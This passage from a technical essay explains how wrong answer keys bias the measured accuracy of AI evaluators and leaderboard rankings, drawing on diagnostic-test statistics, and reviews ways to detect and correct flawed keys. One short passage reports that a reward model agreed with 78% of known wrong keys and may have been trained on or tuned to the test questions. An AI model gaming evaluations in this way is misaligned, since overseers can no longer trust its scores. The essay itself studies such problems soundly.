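They also applied it to real data on a smear test for precancerous cells, with a biopsy as the reference. The smear test found 40 of the 62 cases identified by the biopsy, an apparent sensitivity of 65%. Using an earlier study's estimate of 91% for the biopsy's specificity, they corrected the smear test's sensitivity to 89%. But small changes in that estimate greatly change the result. A biopsy specificity of 95% would have given a corrected sensitivity of 75%, and 88% would have given an impossible 106%.

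Hui and Walter found a method that doesn't require known error rates. They apply both tests to two populations with different rates of disease and assume that each test has the same error rates in both. There are six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of sick people in each population. Each population provides three independent counts, and the six counts together are just enough to solve for the six unknowns.

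They tried this method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the established test missed 3.4% of infected people and the new one 3.1%. The rates were similar in patients whose infection had been confirmed by bacterial culture, at 3.0% and 3.3%. The method could also work for answer keys, with the key as one test and an evaluator as the other. It would need two sets of proposed answers, one with many more right answers than the other.

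However, the method still assumes independent errors. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But an AI evaluator and an answer key can share errors if the evaluator learned from the same textbook as the key's author.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why different doctors' errors are normally dependent. Doctors with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, and everyone finds borderline patients harder than clear ones. A method that assumes independent errors counts the resulting extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it underestimates the error rates.

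In one of Walter and Irwig's examples, three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The method estimated that the second reader missed 36% of cases and the other two about 25% each. The second reader may be worse, but Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third may have made the same errors, which would make the second look less skilled. Likewise, an evaluator that disagrees with both the key and the other evaluators may be less accurate, or the key and the other evaluators may share errors.

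The effect can be large. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects only half of the sick people and a new test detects 80%. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. If the two tests tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the measured sensitivity is 96%, because the reference test also misses most of the patients the new test misses.

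### What a pooled score hides

People rely on an evaluator most on research-level questions, where very few others could catch its mistakes. Its errors on these questions are therefore the most likely to do lasting damage, and its measured accuracy is also least reliable there.

Reports often give a single score for the whole set, which hides the problem. Suppose a set has 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard questions, with the error rates from the first table. Evaluator A has the accuracies in that table. Evaluator B is identical to A on easy and medium questions, but on hard ones it agrees with every wrong key and is right on 90% of the rest.

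| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy, whole set | 90% | 93% |
| True accuracy, whole set | 94% | 92% |
| Measured accuracy, hard band | 62% | 93% |
| True accuracy, hard band | 80% | 63% |

Anyone choosing by the pooled score would pick B, although it makes nearly twice as many mistakes on hard questions. The overall key error rate is only about 5%, and correcting B's pooled score for it raises the score from 93% to a plausible 98%. In the hard band alone, the same correction gives 158%, which is impossible.

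Separate scores for each band show where the two evaluators differ. B also scores higher in the hard band, so the scores alone can't show which evaluator is more accurate, but a specialist who examined a few dozen of the disagreements would soon find that A was often right and the key wrong.

### Do rankings survive?

Correcting wrong keys has mostly preserved the ranking of models, so one could argue that errors in their exact scores matter little. The order of models changed little on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. On ImageNet-Hard, where about a third of the ImageNet pictures had no correct accepted answer, Guo found that correction moved the top ten models by at most two places. The rank correlation was 0.90, which means about 95% of pairs of models kept their order.

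This happened even though many individual marks changed. The best model gained credit on 26% of the pictures it had originally failed and lost credit on 13% of those it had passed. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out because the model had originally passed almost twice as many pictures as it had failed.

The theory explains why wrong keys often leave rankings unchanged. If errors are independent and e is below 50%, a more accurate evaluator always has the higher expected score. But wrong keys shrink the gap between expected scores, which makes chance reversals more likely. Suppose two evaluators with true accuracies of 95% and 80% judge the same 100 proposed answers and err independently. With perfect keys, the less accurate one scores higher less than once in a thousand tests. With a key error rate of 30%, it does so about once in ten, and a tester would need nearly seven times as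 many questions to tell the two apart as reliably as with perfect keys.

Shared errors can reverse a ranking even in a test with unlimited questions. From the formula m = a − e + 2j, the worse evaluator scores higher if its shared errors exceed the better one's by more than half of the true gap. If the true gap is four points, two extra points of shared errors cancel the lead. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports the same pattern for medical tests. In its simulations, an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only if one test's errors closely followed the reference's and the other's did not.

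Rankings are fairly reliable when systems differ a lot in accuracy and share the key's errors at similar rates. They are much less reliable at the top of a leaderboard. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether systems can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses, notes that a few percent of wrong labels can determine the order of systems that score within a point of each other. GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the repaired questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

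*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which errors made a ranking of systems largely unreliable. The systems translate plain questions into database queries, and the answer key is a query written by an expert. In one sample from the BIRD benchmark, 52.8% of the examples had errors. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the official query also counted kindergarten, so a system that correctly excluded kindergarten could be marked wrong.

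Jin and colleagues corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. Some systems moved by as many as nine places in the ranking, and one rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was only 0.32, though with 16 systems the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. An unusual sample does not explain the low correlation, because the original results on these 100 questions agreed well with those on the full set (0.85).

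A ranking also can't show whether an evaluator is good enough to use. A laboratory that wants at least 75% accuracy on hard questions before it lets an evaluator work unsupervised needs to know the evaluator's true accuracy. If it relied on measured accuracy, it would reject evaluator A, which meets the standard, and accept evaluator B, which is wrong more than a third of the time.

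## Finding and correcting wrong keys

The correction formula gives misleading results when an evaluator shares the key's errors, so finding and fixing the wrong keys is a better remedy. Few builders can pay specialists to rework every hard question, so the cheaper methods start by selecting the questions whose keys look most doubtful.

### Key validation by examination boards

Professional examination boards check their answer keys after candidates sit an exam but before releasing scores. ABIM (2024) describes this process at the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies physicians. For every question, the board's statisticians calculate the correlation between answering it correctly and doing well on the whole exam. If strong candidates tend to miss a question that weak ones get right, the board sends it to the physician who chairs the committee for that specialty. If the chair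 finds that the question has no single best answer, the board leaves it out of the scoring.

Schnabel (2018), in *The Science of Testing*, calls this process key validation and gives an example from the American Board of Ophthalmology. The key is A, but only 30% of candidates choose it, while 50% choose B and 10% each choose C and D. Those who choose B tend to have high scores overall. Here is one way that 100 candidates could produce this result, with an invented split between the top and bottom halves:

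| Option | Top half (50 people) | Bottom half (50 people) | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the key) | 10 | 20 | −20 points |
| B | 38 | 12 | +52 points |
| C | 1 | 9 | −16 points |
| D | 1 | 9 | −16 points |

The last column is a simple version of the statistic. In a sound question it is normally positive for the key and negative for the other options, but here it is positive for B and negative for the key, A. The board would ask an ophthalmologist to look closely at B. If B also turned out to be correct, everyone who chose A or B would get credit. Schnabel adds that medical practice changes fast enough that a fair question can become unfair within a few months.

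The statistic can only suggest that a key is wrong. A question on a narrow specialty can favour people who do badly elsewhere, even if its key is right. The statistic also misses a wrong key when strong candidates make the same mistake as the author, and it can't be calculated if nobody gives the official answer. This is a serious problem for short-answer sets built with a failure screen, where questions with wrong keys and sound but very hard questions both end up with no answers that match the key.

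Truong and colleagues applied statistics of this kind to nine AI benchmarks and had experts inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 had real flaws, including scoring faults. On GSM8K, the method helped find 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues' earlier revision had missed. But each statistic flagged different questions, and none found every flawed one. AI benchmarks also have far fewer test-takers than a national exam. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training add little new information.

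### Do stronger models move towards the key or away from it?

Sander Land and Daniel Bikel developed a more elaborate version in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, the May 2026 study that flagged six GPQA questions. They gave 114 models 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are ordinary multiple choice, and the other four test evaluators by asking them to pick the best of several responses.

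For each question, they fitted a curve for the chance P that a model of ability θ matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how steeply the curve changes. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d. Difficulty moves the curve sideways, so if a question is hard but sound, strong enough models still match the key and d stays near 1. If the key is wrong, the strongest models give a different answer and d falls towards zero.

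Land and Bikel fitted a curve to each question's answers twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared the fits. Suppose 25% of weak models, 15% of middling ones and 2% of strong ones give the answer in the key. The d = 0 curve fits better, so the question is queued for review. If the figures were 25%, 30% and 60%, the d = 1 curve would fit better, and the question would look hard rather than wrongly keyed.

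Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys, leaving aside those with no clear best answer. Of all 874 questions the method flagged, 81% had wrong or debatable keys, compared with 3% of the rest. A much cruder ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models missed the key, did almost as well, with 91.5% in its top 200. Most of the useful information therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the key, and the curve adds a little.

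However, "wrong" here means wrong according to GPT-5.4. Nobody could check 20,000 questions by hand, so Land and Bikel showed GPT-5.4 the arguments of a few models on each side and asked for a verdict. A strong model graded a ranking that depends on strong models' judgments. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114, but removing it barely changed the ranking. That rules out a simple kind of circularity, though not a mistake that strong models share. When Land and Bikel read the top questions themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 caught many real failures but sometimes upheld a debatable key.

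The 95% also doesn't cover expert-level keys, because Land and Bikel did not check the GPQA keys. The method is poorly suited to very hard questions because it needs a range of models that includes many able ones. In the top 100, 98% of the keys were wrong when the method used all 114 models, 90% when it used 29 and 71% when it used seven. The method also had to set aside 27 questions on which no general-purpose model matched the key, because a curve fitted to them has no slope. Land and Bikel read those 27 by hand, which would not be feasible for a whole set of questions that models fail.

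Many of the confirmed errors came from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, which were used to build newer benchmarks. Correcting an error in the original set does not correct it in the benchmarks built from it.

### What known wrong keys can show about an evaluator

Once someone has found a few dozen wrong keys, they can count how many an evaluator agrees with. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, the reward model mentioned earlier, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys detected in the benchmarks for evaluators, while its peers agreed with 38%. It also ranked high on the leaderboard of one of those benchmarks.

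The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may have included some of the test questions. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on these tests. Land and Bikel had no access to the training data and could not tell which had happened. The model did not stand out on the factual multiple-choice questions, so it does not seem to favor wrong answers in general.

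A count like this is the most direct way to measure shared errors, but it is probably too low for most models. The method detects a wrong key only when strong models reject it, so it misses any mistake that the key shares with nearly all strong models.

### AI reviewers

A builder can also ask one model to read a question with its official solution and list any faults, then have experts judge whether those faults are real. This avoids collecting answers from dozens of models. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to check each task's instructions, reference solution and scoring program against one another. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified, for less than $15. In a separate set of 102 scientific tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review, the models found 12 defects, and the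 set's creators confirmed all of them.

In one of those defects, the instructions named one data file, but the reference solution used another. In another, the task asked for drugs in chemical notation, but the scoring program looked for their ordinary names. A careful reader can spot mismatches like these without solving the task. However, a wrong key to a mathematics question may come from an otherwise consistent solution with one false step.

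Models can also accept a false step because it is presented as already checked. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reviewed other models' solutions to very hard science questions. One solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a certain number to be prime, and the auditor accepted it. A human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1,867. The experts in that study also judged about 3% of the sampled questions defective. On two of these, the auditor had flagged a model's reasoning as suspicious when the problem was impossible to solve.

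### The trouble with rechecking only disagreements

To save money, builders often recheck a key only where a model disagrees with it. The review of FrontierMath relied on flags raised by AI, and several of the audits described earlier examined only models' failures. This method finds many wrong keys but gives a biased measure of accuracy.

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 proposed answers, and wrong keys reverse the expected verdict on 20 of them. The evaluator agrees with five of the 20 wrong keys.

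| | Evaluator agrees with the key | Evaluator disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Key right | 70 | 10 |
| Key wrong | 5 | 15 |

The evaluator is right 85 times (70 + 15), but its measured accuracy is 75%. Specialists recheck the 25 disagreements without making any mistakes. They correct 15 keys and uphold ten, which raises measured accuracy to 90%. Nobody rechecked the other five wrong keys, so the evaluator still gets credit for agreeing with them.

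In the notation used earlier, where a is true accuracy, e the key error rate and j the share of questions on which the evaluator and the key are both wrong, the recheck changes the score from a − e + 2j to a + j. In this example the recheck improves the score, from ten points too low to five too high. But if the evaluator had shared ten of the 20 errors, its original score would have been exactly right, and the recheck would have made it ten points too high. In general, the recheck moves the score further from true accuracy whenever the evaluator shares more than a third of the key's errors, unless it shares all of them.

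The corrected key also favours the evaluator that helped to correct it. Another evaluator will lose five points if it rightly rejects the five wrong answers that remain, and the builders may now describe the key as verified.

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. They used it to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia, which were probably better than the older tests used as the reference. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the procedure overstates a new test's accuracy even when a perfect test settles every disagreement, and argued that researchers should stop using it. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, likewise knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by rechecking only the disagreements, and asks for a recheck of at least some of the agreements too.

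In AI research, *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to test whether two models could spot unsupported claims in summaries of news articles. In one set of 235 summaries, at least one model disagreed with the official label on 41. Two of the researchers re-examined those 41, and the team kept the other 194 labels. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 88% to 96%.

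Some of that gain is probably real, but the procedure favoured the models in other ways. The two adjudicators saw each model's explanation before deciding. When they could not agree, the team took a majority vote of five labels, including two from the models.

Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would remove most of the bias. For 1,000 verdicts in the same proportions as the table, specialists would recheck all 250 disagreements and a random 150 of the 750 agreements. They would find about ten shared errors in the sample, which implies about 50 among all 750 and brings the estimate back to 85%, give or take three points. This takes 400 checks instead of 1,000.

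### Planting errors on purpose

A tester can also avoid doubtful keys by having an expert insert a mistake into a correct solution so that the final answer changes. If the original solution was right, an evaluator that accepts the altered one is wrong.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 expert validators, most with PhDs, work through GPQA Diamond. A model drafted a misleading solution to each of the 198 questions, and the experts reworked 165 of the drafts, where possible making the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with web access. The team also marked seven questions as unreliable because experts strongly disputed the official answer or explanation. The best models now miss about seven questions on Diamond, but nobody seems to have checked whether they are the same ones.

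Another set of 187 worked solutions in mathematics, science and finance yielded only 95 usable pairs. Some of the original solutions contained mistakes, and some of the planted errors made no sense. Four of the flawed solutions still reached the correct final answer.

The main weakness of testing with planted errors is that they are often easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a score that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. For the kinds of error that an AI judge has to spot, the score withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors but only 44% of a model's own wrong answers. The 70–90% figure overstates how well the score detects planted errors, because it had already withheld at least a third of the same answers before anyone altered them.

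Results also depend on the kind of error the tester plants. In *EngTrace* (2025), which uses engineering problems, four AI judges reported at most about a third of 60 conceptual mistakes, such as a misstated formula. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers and found that the AI systems struggled most with omissions. This is worrying for expert-level questions, where the error may be a missing assumption.

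Planting works for any question with a trusted solution, but it requires some expert editing. It can't be used when the only known solution is in doubt, which is also when an evaluator is hardest to test.

### Full independent solutions

The most obvious check is to have someone else answer the question without seeing the key. School testing programs do this routinely. According to the Florida Department of Education's *Validating FCAT Scores*, two people answered every test before printing, and a third compared their answers with the key.

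On harder questions, experts often disagree with the key and nobody can tell which is wrong. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions, four-fifths of which GPT-4 had failed according to the key. The clinicians could search the web and took a median of 29 minutes per question, or roughly 300 hours in all. On 97 questions, neither gave the official answer. Either the key or both clinicians may have been wrong. Most of the clinicians had also trained under British standards, while the exam was American.

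The clinicians were not fully independent either, because they could read GPT-4's answer while they worked. Partway through, the team told them that the model had done badly on these questions. After that, the clinician who worked on every question agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the key 58% of the time, up from 46%. Agreement rates hardly changed for the other clinicians, who had shared the second set of answers. A solver who sees any proposed answer, official or not, is therefore a weaker check than one who sees none.

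For research-level questions, the main obstacle is time. Checking each FrontierMath key once would take over 3,000 hours, according to the earlier rough estimate. Independent solving can in principle cover every question, including those where the key and the models agree. It fails when the author is the only available person who can solve the problem, and it can't expose errors that the solvers share with the author.

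### Adjudication with written reasons

Adjudication takes less expert time than solving every question again, because it covers only the disputed ones. If the experts write down their reasons, the adjudicator can look for the mistake that caused the disagreement, though in a borderline case there may not be one.

*HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what a given character would do, offers a typical case. Three experts answered 176 questions with the key hidden, and all three matched it on 157. A fourth expert adjudicated the other 19 and upheld the key every time. This is not very surprising, since two of the three experts had already chosen the official answer on each of those questions. But the adjudicator knew which answer was official, which makes it easy to defer to the key. It would be safer to show the adjudicator the competing answers and reasons without revealing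 which answer is the key or which came from a model.

Adjudication can't correct a wrong key that nobody has disputed. It also helps little when a proof is so specialised that the adjudicator has to take one side's central claim on trust. Builders can drop disputed questions instead, but this removes hard and borderline questions along with the faulty ones, which changes what the set tests.

### Computer-checked keys

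In mathematics, a computer can check the argument behind an answer. The author writes the question and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and the software verifies every step, catching false steps that human readers miss. Apart from rare bugs in Lean, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, however long or strange the proof is.

Lean's check doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means the same as the question. Suppose the question is "What is the smallest whole number whose half is greater than 3?" The answer is 7, since half of 7 is 3.5. But Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so in a careless translation half of 7 is 3 and the smallest solution is 8. Lean would correctly certify 8 for the formal statement, but 8 would be the wrong key for the original question.

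Somebody therefore still has to compare the two statements, which is usually much less work than checking a proof but requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems with no answer key, because a model scores only by submitting a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. Epoch AI took formal statements for 50 of the problems from an existing project. It had AI write the other 18, and warned that these might contain errors until more Lean experts had reviewed them.

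The proofs can be long and expensive. When an OpenAI model settled a famous problem about distances between points, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems for $47 to $1,384 per successful attempt, but all attempts together cost over $220,000. An author who already has a proof should pay far less.

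Computer proof checking could cover much of a set like FrontierMath, where most answers are numbers supported by a proof. It is least practical for research-level math problems that draw on areas missing from Lean's library. It can't check answers about the most likely reaction mechanism or the best treatment for a patient, because they can't be stated as theorems and proved.
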